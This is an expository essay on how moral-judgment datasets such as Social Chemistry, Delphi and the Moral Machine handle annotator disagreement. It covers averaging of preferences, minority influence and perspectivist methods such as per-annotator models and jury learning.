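Matching the inherited label is a stricter test, but on a contested item the result depends partly on which worker supplied the label. If 40% of workers would side with Dana and only one worker supplies the label, a model that predicts the majority view has a 40% chance of being marked wrong. Delphi's score of 93.5% suggests that such items are fairly rare. No model could match more than 60% of the labels on items this divided, on average, so at most about one item in six could be as divided as the wedding.

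However, the wording of the items may weaken this inference. A worker who has decided that changing plans is sometimes fine writes "change plans if there's a good reason". A model can then easily predict the worker's label from the added condition, even if people would disagree about the situation that prompted the rule.

### Describing opinion or giving a verdict

Like Lourie and colleagues, Delphi's developers call their work descriptive ethics. They want to model claims such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", not the prescriptive claim "abandoning babies is bad".

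Delphi's developers trace their method to a "decision procedure for ethics" that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would present many moral cases to many people, look for patterns in their judgments, and state these as general principles that also apply to new cases. Focusing on widely shared patterns would filter out personal quirks and biases. This gives the developers a principled reason to look past individual disagreement.

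The Norm Bank only partly fits that procedure, because identifying shared judgments requires several people's verdicts on the same case, and most rules in Social Chemistry have only one worker's rating. Delphi can compare similar cases, but it can't directly distinguish an odd label that came from an unusual case from one that came from an unusual worker.

Rawls's procedure also can't correct a prejudice that most people share. The developers acknowledge this, and note that Rawls added principles of justice in 1971 to guide and correct common opinion. They tested Delphi against one such standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using statements that paired 38 rights with 213 social groups. In 1.3% of cases, Delphi did not affirm that the group had the right, most often for groups such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the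 rate fell to 0.2%. The developers counted every such failure as a sign of bias, without first checking whether the public agreed with the statement, as a purely descriptive test would require. For human rights, they were therefore treating some answers as mistaken regardless of public opinion.

*A Word on Machine Ethics*, which responds to the first version of the Delphi paper, argues that the model is prescriptive rather than descriptive, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be. The response also rejects the comparison between averaging moral judgments and averaging guesses at a quantity, such as the weight of an ox. Anyone can check an ox's weight, but the response calls it a "category error" to treat morality as the same kind of question. It adds that dissenters can challenge the prevailing view in a public debate, but a model that returns the average gives them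 no way to do so. The workers who supplied the judgments have no control over the new verdicts either.

In their 2022 revision, the developers reply that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. They compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their moral views since 1981 and publishes the results. They do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions, though they recognise that people might treat it as an authority.

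The comparison with a survey is fair as far as intentions go, but a survey reports results by country or region and shows how many people gave each answer. Delphi outputs "It's wrong" with no indication of who thinks so or how many people do. By the developers' own distinction, that output is prescriptive in form. An output such as "about 60% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would meet much of the objection and preserve the disagreement.

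The developers don't think they need to settle whether moral truths exist, because people who reject moral realism can still see the average as a first summary of what humans have constructed. *A Word on Machine Ethics* separately argues that a collection of diverse judgments will contain contradictions, so one can't derive a coherent set of norms from it.

The developers call this argument "philosophically mistaken" because contradictory inputs are not an obstacle in themselves. Scientists often begin with contradictory measurements, and moral philosophers with conflicting intuitions. In a method called wide reflective equilibrium, philosophers revise their judgments and principles until the two fit together.

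That reply rebuts the claim that the inputs must be consistent, but a philosopher revises a judgment for a reason, whereas Delphi's training favours whichever answer is more common for similar items. The developers concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as these theories require. Its own answers can also be inconsistent. For example, it labels practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 pm but "rude" at 12:30.

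### Whose judgments Delphi matches

To support their approach, Delphi's developers cite research suggesting that people's intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly for Social Chemistry and Delphi in *NLPositionality*. They recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves, and 612 of them gave 11,294 verdicts on 300 Social Chemistry items. They deliberately chose items likely to be subjective.

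Santy and colleagues averaged each demographic group's verdicts on each item, then calculated how those averages correlated with the original labels and with Delphi's output. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The researchers also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model. The table shows some of the results. Its country groups are based on where people had lived longest.

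| Group | Verdicts | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American countries | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

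Santy and colleagues conclude that Social Chemistry aligns best with young, white, college-educated people from English-speaking countries, and that Delphi shows a similar but weaker pattern. But Delphi's highest correlation with any group of countries was with the Baltic states (0.72), a figure based on only 140 verdicts.

Other differences between countries are also less certain than they look, because the groups vary so much in size. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 verdicts per item, and people from Latin America gave fewer than one. An average of only one or two verdicts depends heavily on who happened to answer, which lowers its correlation with any label. Agreement among the Latin American volunteers was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. If each of their averages rests on one or two verdicts, a standard correction for this noise would raise their correlation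 with Social Chemistry from 0.45 to between 0.64 and 0.78. The figure for English-speaking countries would hardly change, at 0.77. Much of the gap could therefore be due to sample size.

The difference between native and non-native English speakers is better supported, since even the smaller group gave about seven verdicts per item. But it doesn't necessarily show a difference in moral outlook because, as with the Indian workers who relabelled ETHICS, some non-native speakers may have misread the items.

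Other disagreements in the data look more like differences of outlook. Women gave "Telling a woman what to do" an average rating of −1.33, and men gave it −0.38. Santy and colleagues classify the first rating as "It's bad" and the second as "It's okay". A single answer can match only one of these groups, and even a soft label wouldn't show that the split was related to gender.

Users can put some context into the question themselves. Delphi answers that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But its developers found that it called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it offensive. Adding a country to the question helps only if the model has learned something about that country's norms, and the judgments in the Norm Bank come mostly from Americans.

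In 2022, Delphi's developers argued that language models need explicit training on moral judgments because general training teaches them very little about morality. A year later, GPT-4, a general model, had a higher correlation than Delphi with volunteers from six of the nine groups of countries.

### Keeping several answers in Delphi+

Delphi's developers did preserve some disagreement in a later version, Delphi+. They selected 78,131 queries that users had typed into the demo, many of them about gender, race or other social identities. Several workers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The developers added about 200,000 of the resulting labels to the training data and kept the different answers when workers disagreed.

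Training on several answers to the same query gives the model direct evidence that people disagree about it. But the procedure probably understates that disagreement, because workers saw Delphi's answer first and had less to do if they accepted it. A worker who was undecided about Dana could have left "It's wrong" in place.

Delphi+ failed to agree with human rights in 0.68% of test cases, compared with 1.3% for Delphi, and the two did about equally well on the Norm Bank. The developers changed the choice of topics and began keeping several answers at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement. They report no test of whether Delphi+ is less confident about queries that divided its annotators. Delphi+ still returns one answer per question, and the developers list "distributional moral opinions", meaning confidence scores for several possible judgments, as a subject for future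 research.

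## What did the Moral Machine record, and what is lost when its answers are averaged?

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Between June 2016 and December 2017 it collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Like most rules in Social Chemistry, a typical Moral Machine item still has too few verdicts to show how much people disagree.

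Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. Each dilemma showed two outcomes under the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor had to click on one. In one dilemma, a car that stays on course kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men versus women, young versus old, fit versus unfit, high versus low status, humans versus pets, and more lives versus fewer. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

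These choices allow about 26 million different dilemmas, so the average dilemma received fewer than two answers. Unlike a Scruples anecdote, a typical Moral Machine dilemma has too few answers to tally. Researchers can see disagreement only by pooling dilemmas that share a feature, such as all choices between young and old.

The Moral Machine's published data link each choice to an anonymous visitor. Researchers can check whether the same people dissent each time, which they can't do with soft labels. The project did not aggregate answers during collection, so whether the disagreement is preserved depends on how researchers analyze the data.

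### Component effects

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is the probability that visitors spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones, averaged over everything else that varied.

Suppose 100 visitors choose between a child crossing legally and an old man crossing illegally, and 90 spare the child. Another 100 see the same two people with the signals reversed, and 60 spare the child. Across both groups, visitors spared the child 150 times out of 200 and the old man 50 times, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. They spared the person crossing legally 90 + 40 = 130 times and the person crossing illegally 70 times, so the effect of legality is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

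In the real data, the effect of age was 0.49. Since one group survives whenever the other dies, this means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. At least three different populations would produce that figure:

- 74.5% of visitors always spare the young, and 25.5% always spare the old.
- Every visitor spares the young about three times out of four, depending on the other details.
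- 49% of visitors always spare the young. The other 51% ignore age, so they spare the young half the time.

All three populations average 0.49, but only the first contains two opposed camps. In the second, everyone has the same outlook. In the third, nobody favours the old, and a slight majority thinks age shouldn't matter.

Careless answers also shrink the average effect. Visitors who click at random favor neither side on average, so if one in ten did this, a measured effect of 0.50 would be 0.56 among the rest. Misread pictures could also shrink it. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who clicked a button to read a description of the characters. Some of the others may have mistaken, say, a doctor for an ordinary pedestrian, which would be annotation error. But people who read descriptions may simply have stronger preferences.

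### Shared preferences and three groups of countries

Worldwide, visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and people crossing legally.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 visitors. They put each effect on a common scale and used a clustering algorithm to group countries with similar results. It found three clusters:

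| Cluster | Includes | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Usually lies between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories | Stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

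These differences are mostly of degree. For example, visitors in nearly all countries preferred to spare women, but the preference was stronger in countries where women have better health and survival prospects. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people who cross legally over those who don't were each about equally strong in all the clusters.

Awad and colleagues also looked for differences in preferences between kinds of people, using 492,921 visitors who answered a survey. Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion all had small effects, and none reversed a preference. They conclude that individual variations are "not essential information for policymakers".

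That conclusion is too strong if "individual variations" means disagreement in general. If 75% of men and 75% of women spare the young, gender explains none of the disagreement, but a quarter of respondents still choose otherwise. The survey results show that these six characteristics don't predict who dissents, without showing how many people do.

### A model for every voter

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) made more use of the individual answers. They had 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters, and proposed a way for a car to choose between outcomes on the voters' behalf.

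Their first step after collecting the data is to estimate a set of weights **β** for each voter. Each weight describes how much one feature, such as the number of girls spared, counts for or against an outcome. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is:

*P*(*x* over *z*) = Φ(**β** · (*x* − *z*))

The dot product multiplies each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adds the results. The normal distribution function Φ converts this total into a probability. If a voter's weights give one outcome a score of 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1 and she chooses the first outcome 84% of the time.

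Noothigattu and colleagues then average the weights over all voters. In an emergency, the car would use the averaged weights to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score. They prove that this outcome would also win under many standard voting rules applied to the averaged model. They intend this method only for cases where technical measures can't avoid the dilemma and legal rules don't settle it.

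In dilemmas with two outcomes, the averaged model made the same choice as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This figure measures how little averaging changes the result of that vote. It doesn't measure moral accuracy, or even agreement with real voters, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test dilemmas.

The individual models are also uncertain. Each has 23 weights, but voters answered only about 14 dilemmas on average, so many different sets of weights would fit one person's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the possibility that some visitors were poorly informed or hasty. They believe much of this noise cancels out when they combine the models, and they cite an earlier argument that aggregation can also cancel out individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes".

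Averaging cancels a settled minority view against the majority's, just as it probably cancels out random clicks, so we can't infer that an answer was a mistake because it disappears in the average.

The system also put the data to a new use. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the experiment's purpose as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues, who include Awad, agree that the website was originally meant to study how people decide, and say their own work began when they realised that the answers could also be used to automate decisions. Other researchers later used the dilemmas to test language models.

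### Sixty against forty

Suppose a car must choose between outcome A, which spares a child, and outcome B, which spares an old man. Sixty percent of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, with equal strength. Give the first group a weight of +1 on sparing the child and the second group −1. The average weight is:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

This average is positive, so the car chooses A in every such crash. The 40% affect the size of the average but don't change any of the car's decisions. In 1,000 crashes, it spares the child 1,000 times, as it would if everyone had preferred A.

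Averaging can override the majority because it takes the strength of preferences into account. If the 40% had a weight of −2, the average would be −0.2 and the car would always choose B, against the majority's preference. In this model, though, a large weight mainly means that someone answers consistently. A visitor who cares deeply but finds the choices hard can get smaller weights than one who applies a simple rule without much thought.

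Minorities do better when people disagree about several features at once. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this case in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. They assume two groups whose members all have the same weights as the rest of their group, and they give both groups' weights the same overall strength. Each set of weights is an arrow in a space of features, and only the direction of the averaged arrow affects decisions. If all directions of difference between two outcomes are equally likely, the share of disputes that the minority wins is:

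(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

The table applies this formula to minorities of two sizes.

| Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 67% | 34% | 12% |
| 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority wins some disputes because the groups can care about different things. If the majority cares mostly about age and the minority mostly about legality, the minority can win when the ages are similar but only one person is crossing legally. In the choice between the child and the old man, the groups can disagree about only one feature, so it corresponds to the last row. Averaging therefore gives a minority the least influence when its views differ most from the majority's.

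People may stop answering honestly if they know how the system works. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate its weights so that the average matches its true preferences, whatever the minority reports. With a 40% minority, if the groups disagree on less than about 77% of cases, there is a stable outcome in which neither group gains by changing its report and the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since most played before anyone had proposed using their answers to control a car.

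### Medians and lotteries

Feffer and colleagues also consider two alternatives to averaging, in theory rather than on the Moral Machine data. One is to take the median of each weight. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but if there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

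The other alternative, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows their preferences. In 1,000 crashes, the car would choose A about 600 times and B about 400 times. Nobody gains by lying, because their stated preferences might be the ones the car uses. But each decision ignores everyone else's views, and two identical crashes could end differently depending on who was picked. Feffer and colleagues cite objections that the method leaves too much to chance for momentous choices.

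Proportional influence is a reasonable goal if both views are legitimate, or if nobody can tell which is right. If sparing the child is correct, a lottery makes the wrong choice 40% of the time and averaging never does, but averaging is always wrong if sparing the old man is correct. Feffer and colleagues don't expect a better voting rule to reconcile conflicting values by itself, and suggest that people also need ways to debate those values.

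Noothigattu and colleagues also mention the possibility of summarising the voters with several models instead of one. That could preserve a few distinct outlooks, but the car would still need a rule for choosing between them.

### Letting individuals vary around a group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) stop short of combining people's preferences. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, they also estimate weights for each visitor, but assume that people in the same group, such as a country, have related values:

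*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵢ is one person's set of weights and *w*ᵍ is the group's average, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. Σᵍ describes how much individuals' weights vary around that average and which weights tend to vary together. For example, a person who gives extra weight to babies probably does so for pregnant women too. Kim and colleagues interpret a larger spread as greater diversity of opinion, whereas someone using a noise model would treat it as a higher rate of error.

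The model supplements each person's few answers with the group's average. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is +2, but Nora's answers alone give an estimate of −2. If the two sources are equally informative, the model estimates her weight as 0. With more answers from Nora, the estimate moves towards −2. This is sensible for prediction, but it makes a dissenter who has answered only 13 dilemmas look more conventional than she is.

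The model also assumes that people's weights within a country follow a single bell curve, which can make two opposed camps look like a population with many moderates. If 60% of a country had a weight of +2 and 40% had −2, a bell curve with the same average and spread would put about 38% of people between −1 and +1, although nobody is in that range.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on a sample of 10,000 visitors. They fitted it to eight of each visitor's answers and used it to predict the other five. Its predictions were more accurate when each visitor had individual weights than when everyone had the same ones. This is good evidence that some of the disagreement is stable, because random clicking on eight dilemmas wouldn't help to predict answers to the other five. The randomly paired actions in Scruples showed little sign of stable disagreement, but Moral Machine dilemmas repeat the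 same few contrasts.

Some variation also comes from dilemmas that are hard to decide. In a sample of 1,727 American visitors, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predictions of their choices were less certain. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI systems should use response times to separate mistakes from what they call "socially inappropriate moral values". In their example, someone who thinks for a long time and then makes the wrong decision has probably made a mistake. But slow answers could equally come from people who see good reasons on both sides, and the paper gives no test for which values are inappropriate.

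### Did the forced choice create the preferences?

All of these analyses use answers to a question with two options. A visitor who thought the car should ignore age still had to save either the child or the old man. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format made people appear to want cars to discriminate.

In their main study, 2,352 people in the US and UK answered general questions about how to program self-driving cars. About half had to choose between two groups, for example killing men to save women or the reverse. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether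 to save more people or fewer.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third, equal treatment, didn't. Equal treatment could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. On legality, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

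According to the reply, visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could also have ignored it themselves when choosing, and if millions had done so, the effect of age would have been near zero. That is true if nearly everyone ignored age, but an effect of 0.49 is compatible with 51% of visitors ignoring it, as in the third population above. Because visitors had to choose, those who ignored age would have cast some votes for the young and some for the old, and their indifference would have looked like disagreement.

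As further evidence, the reply reports an unpublished part of the experiment in which visitors could set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the lawful remained strong. Equal treatment was the most common position for gender and fitness, which had weaker effects in the dilemmas. The same was true for social status, although visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

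The sliders are a weaker test of views on age than they seem, because each started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made. Someone who had spared several children would have had to drag the age slider back to the middle to express a belief in equality. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who had moved the slider, but its starting position could still have influenced them.

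The results from both methods suggest that many people want equal treatment regardless of gender and status once they can ask for it, but the results on age conflict. People may hold both views, wanting a general rule that ignores age but preferring to save the child in a particular crash. A car's designer would then have to decide which preference to follow.

### Who visited the website

Visitors chose to take part. Most of those who answered the survey were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered by reweighting American visitors to match the US population on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers.

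Reweighting can't correct for differences within a group, such as those between retired women who chose to play the Moral Machine and retired women who never would. The forced-choice half of Bigman and Gray's main study is a useful independent check because its samples roughly matched the US and UK populations. Its results were close to the Moral Machine's, so in those countries the format of the question seems to have mattered more than who answered it.

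Results for countries with few visitors are less certain. If 101 visitors each play one session, they give about 200 answers on age, and the estimated effect of age has a margin of error of about ±0.12. Visitors in poorer countries may also differ more from the rest of their country's population, since taking part required internet access. But the country clusters broadly match cultural groupings from earlier surveys, which would be unlikely if the country results were mostly noise.

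### Advice to policymakers, and differences between countries

Awad and colleagues want policymakers to know what the public thinks, but say that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Their example is the German guidelines from 2017, which prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by age. They warn that officials who adopt such a rule will have to explain it, and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to save someone older, but they don't ask Germany to change the rule. They also say the data are not conclusive evidence of what societies prefer, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

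"The Moral Machine Experiment" treats differences between countries as a possible obstacle to a universal machine ethics rather than as mistakes, and looks for their causes in culture and institutions. For example, participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. Crossing on red may be a smaller fault where it is common, so these participants could be responding to different circumstances. Whether such differences support moral relativism is a separate question.

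Even if answers were averaged within each country, a 40% minority would still lose any dispute over a single feature, and a local majority can be prejudiced. *A Word on Machine Ethics* gives the example of anti-Roma views, which most people hold in some parts of Europe and which a model could learn from their judgments. Bigman and Gray note that forced choices between black and white people might reveal a racial bias but wouldn't show that people want cars to act on it.

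Awad and colleagues come close to calling only one preference an error, the preference for high-status characters. They found that visitors from more unequal countries favoured these characters more strongly, and suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. In their reply, they say the choices may show an "implicit bias" that visitors would probably not want anyone to act on. They cite the sliders as evidence, because visitors most often chose equal treatment there, but a car that followed the averaged choices would still favour executives over homeless people.

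## What do perspectivist approaches do instead?

Perspectivist approaches in natural language processing keep annotators' differing labels through training and evaluation, often with a record of who gave each one. The Moral Machine's data also link every choice to a visitor, but a car that follows averaged preferences does not use that link. Most perspectivist methods come from research on hate speech and emotion, where annotators also disagree a lot and researchers also used to settle disagreements by majority vote.

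Criticism of majority labels predates the term "perspectivism". According to Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, Alm had argued by 2011 that a single real ground truth is neither possible nor essential for subjective language tasks. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty published "Truth is a lie", an article about seven "myths" of human annotation. Basile, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues cite it for the point that people can classify the same thing differently without being wrong. In 2021 they developed such criticisms into a general programme, with a weak and a strong form, and extended it to supposedly objective fields such as medicine.

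In the weak form of perspectivism, researchers collect several verdicts on each item and then reduce them to one label. Even a meeting where experts discuss a case and settle on one position would qualify. In the strong form, researchers keep all the verdicts and use them to train or evaluate the model.

Weak perspectivism differs little from common practice. One method Basile and colleagues list is to collect at least 12 verdicts on each item, keep the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discard the item. ETHICS did much the same with five relabellers. Using more annotators does help, because if people are evenly divided on an item, 12 annotators will split 10–2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, while five will split 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability, as noise models do, also counts as weak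 perspectivism.

Training on soft labels, as Lourie and colleagues did with Scruples, belongs to the strong form. But a soft label doesn't record who disagreed with whom, and several other methods of the strong form are designed to recover that information.

### One output for each annotator

Davani and colleagues give each annotator a separate output layer, called a head, on top of a language model that all annotators share. It works as follows:

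1. The shared model, BERT, converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, *h*(*x*), which is the same for every annotator.
2. Annotator *j*'s head converts this list into probabilities for the labels *j* might give: *p*ⱼ = softmax(*W*ⱼ*h*(*x*) + *b*ⱼ).
3. In training, the penalty for each text is the sum of the cross-entropies for the annotators who labelled it. A head therefore learns only from its own annotator's labels, while the shared model learns from everyone's.
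4. For a new text, every head makes a prediction, including those of annotators who never saw anything like it. A user can read the predictions separately or take their majority.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech. Each post had about three labels, and each annotator had labeled about 4,800 posts on average. When the predicted labels for each post were combined by majority vote, they matched the annotators' majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels.

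A model can predict the majority label better without training on it. Davani and colleagues point out that different annotators see different posts, so two posts with the same offensive phrase can get opposite majority labels merely because different people judged them. Each annotator's own labels are probably more consistent. Sharing one language model across annotators also matters, because training a separate one for each annotator gave an F1 of only 53.5 and took seven times as long.

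### Annotator embeddings

A head needs many labels from one person. Two of the researchers who had filtered moral labels as noise in 2022, Mokhberian and Hopp, later helped to develop an alternative that needs fewer. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, represent each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. They add it to the list for the text:

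*g*(*x*, *a*) = *e*(*x*) + *f*(*a*)

*e*(*x*) represents the text and *f*(*a*) the annotator. One output layer, shared by all annotators, turns their sum into a prediction. The training penalty has two extra terms. One keeps the annotator embeddings small, so the model treats an annotator who gave few labels much like everyone else. The other moves two annotators' embeddings closer when they give the same text the same label, and apart when they don't.

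The table shows F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' labels.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | One head per annotator | Annotator embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Tweets offensive to the annotator | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

On all three datasets, a separate head for each annotator predicted individuals' labels worse than a model that ignored annotator identity. Mokhberian and colleagues attribute this to annotators with too few labels to train a head. Embeddings did better, although their advantage on irony is within the variation between training runs. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) also found that simple embeddings outperformed separate heads across seven datasets. The gains from modelling annotators correlated much more closely with the number of labels per annotator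 than with any other property of the datasets.

### Six annotators in two camps

Suppose six annotators judge hundreds of items about broken commitments. Three consistently put promises to friends first, and the other three put earning a living first. They split three to three on Dana, with the first group blaming her for missing the wedding. They also split three to three on Leo, who turned down a job his family needed because he had promised to help a friend that week. The first group defends him, and the second blames him.

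Both items have a soft label of 0.5. A model that fits these labels perfectly outputs 50% for both Dana and Leo, as it would if all six annotators had answered at random.

With separate heads, the shared model can learn a number for how far an action sacrifices a promise for income, say +1 for Dana and −1 for Leo. If the promise-keepers' heads give this number a weight of 2 and the others give it −2, the predictions are:

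| | "Dana was wrong" | "Leo was wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Each promise-keeper | 88% | 12% |
| Each of the other three | 12% | 88% |
| Average of all six | 50% | 50% |

The soft labels contain only the last row. The other rows are useful when an item has few verdicts. If only two annotators happen to judge a new story about a broken promise, and both are promise-keepers, its soft label will be 100% "wrong" and the story will look uncontested. But the six heads would predict an even split.

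Mokhberian and colleagues' embeddings can't reproduce this table. Their model adds the two lists before a single output layer, so an annotator's embedding raises or lowers the score for "wrong" by the same amount on every item. Matching the promise-keepers requires Dana to score higher than Leo, and matching the others requires the reverse, but adding a constant to both scores can't change their order. The model can therefore represent strict and lenient annotators but not opposed priorities. Training might still separate the two camps' embeddings, and a researcher could notice that.

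Other designs avoid this limit by letting a model process the same text differently for each annotator. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) do this by putting the annotator's identification number in front of the text they give a language model.

### Choosing a jury

Someone with six predicted verdicts may still need one decision. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave the choice of whose verdicts to simulate to the user, typically the person building the classifier:

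1. The user specifies a jury, usually of 12, by allocating seats to individual annotators or to groups, such as six women and six men.
2. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description.
3. A model predicts how each of these jurors would rate the item. It has embeddings for the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups, and its layers allow these to interact.
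4. The program averages the predicted ratings, or takes a majority vote if the task is to choose between labels.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with 100 different juries and returns the decision of the median jury.

In the example of the two camps, a jury of two promise-keepers and one member of the other camp would give an average of 63% for "Dana was wrong" and 37% for "Leo was wrong". If the user replaced one promise-keeper with someone from the other camp, both verdicts would reverse. Another tool in the system searches for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision, which shows the user how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

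Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 107,620 online comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated the toxicity of each comment on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average, and jury learning reduced this to 0.61. The improvement was largest for Black annotators' ratings, where the average difference fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

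They also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators, and they changed an average of 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. However, this compares the juries with the standard classifier, not with the same model using a jury that resembles the original pool, so some decisions may have changed because the model was different. The experiment also doesn't show that the new decisions were better, only that they followed the chosen jurors more closely.

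Unlike real jurors, the simulated jurors don't deliberate. None of them can point out that Dana had called Priya the week before, or persuade another to weigh the promise differently.

### What happens with moral labels

Researchers have applied perspectivist approaches less often to moral data. In 2022, Plepi and colleagues modelled individual Reddit users and, as Mokhberian and colleagues note, examined how personalisation affected different demographic groups. In 2024, Alvarez Nogales and Araque trained separate classifiers on moral-concern labels for tweets from different subsets of annotators, then used a prompted model to combine the outputs. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, report that predictions for individual annotators varied a lot because there was too little data for each.

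Ren and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, the same tweets from which Mokhberian and Hopp had removed "noise". Its 23 trained annotators gave more than 5,000 labels each on average, far more than most crowdworkers give. For each of five moral concerns, the model predicts whether a particular annotator would say that a tweet expresses the virtue, expresses the vice or doesn't mention the concern.

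They compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two others. One adds only 69 numbers, which represent each annotator's fixed tendency towards each of the three answers. The other gives each annotator a separate head. The table shows F1 scores for predicting individual labels, averaged over the three answers.

| Concern | BERT alone | With fixed tendencies | With separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
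| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 |

Annotators' fixed tendencies account for 4.2 of the 10.2 points gained. Ren and colleagues got similar results by counting how often each annotator used each answer, so that part doesn't require a model. The other 6 points come from differences that depend on the tweet, as one would expect if annotators differ in outlook and not only in how readily they see morality in a text. Purity and authority gained the most. Ren and colleagues note that these are also among the concerns on which annotators agreed least, and that fewer people endorse them than endorse care and fairness.

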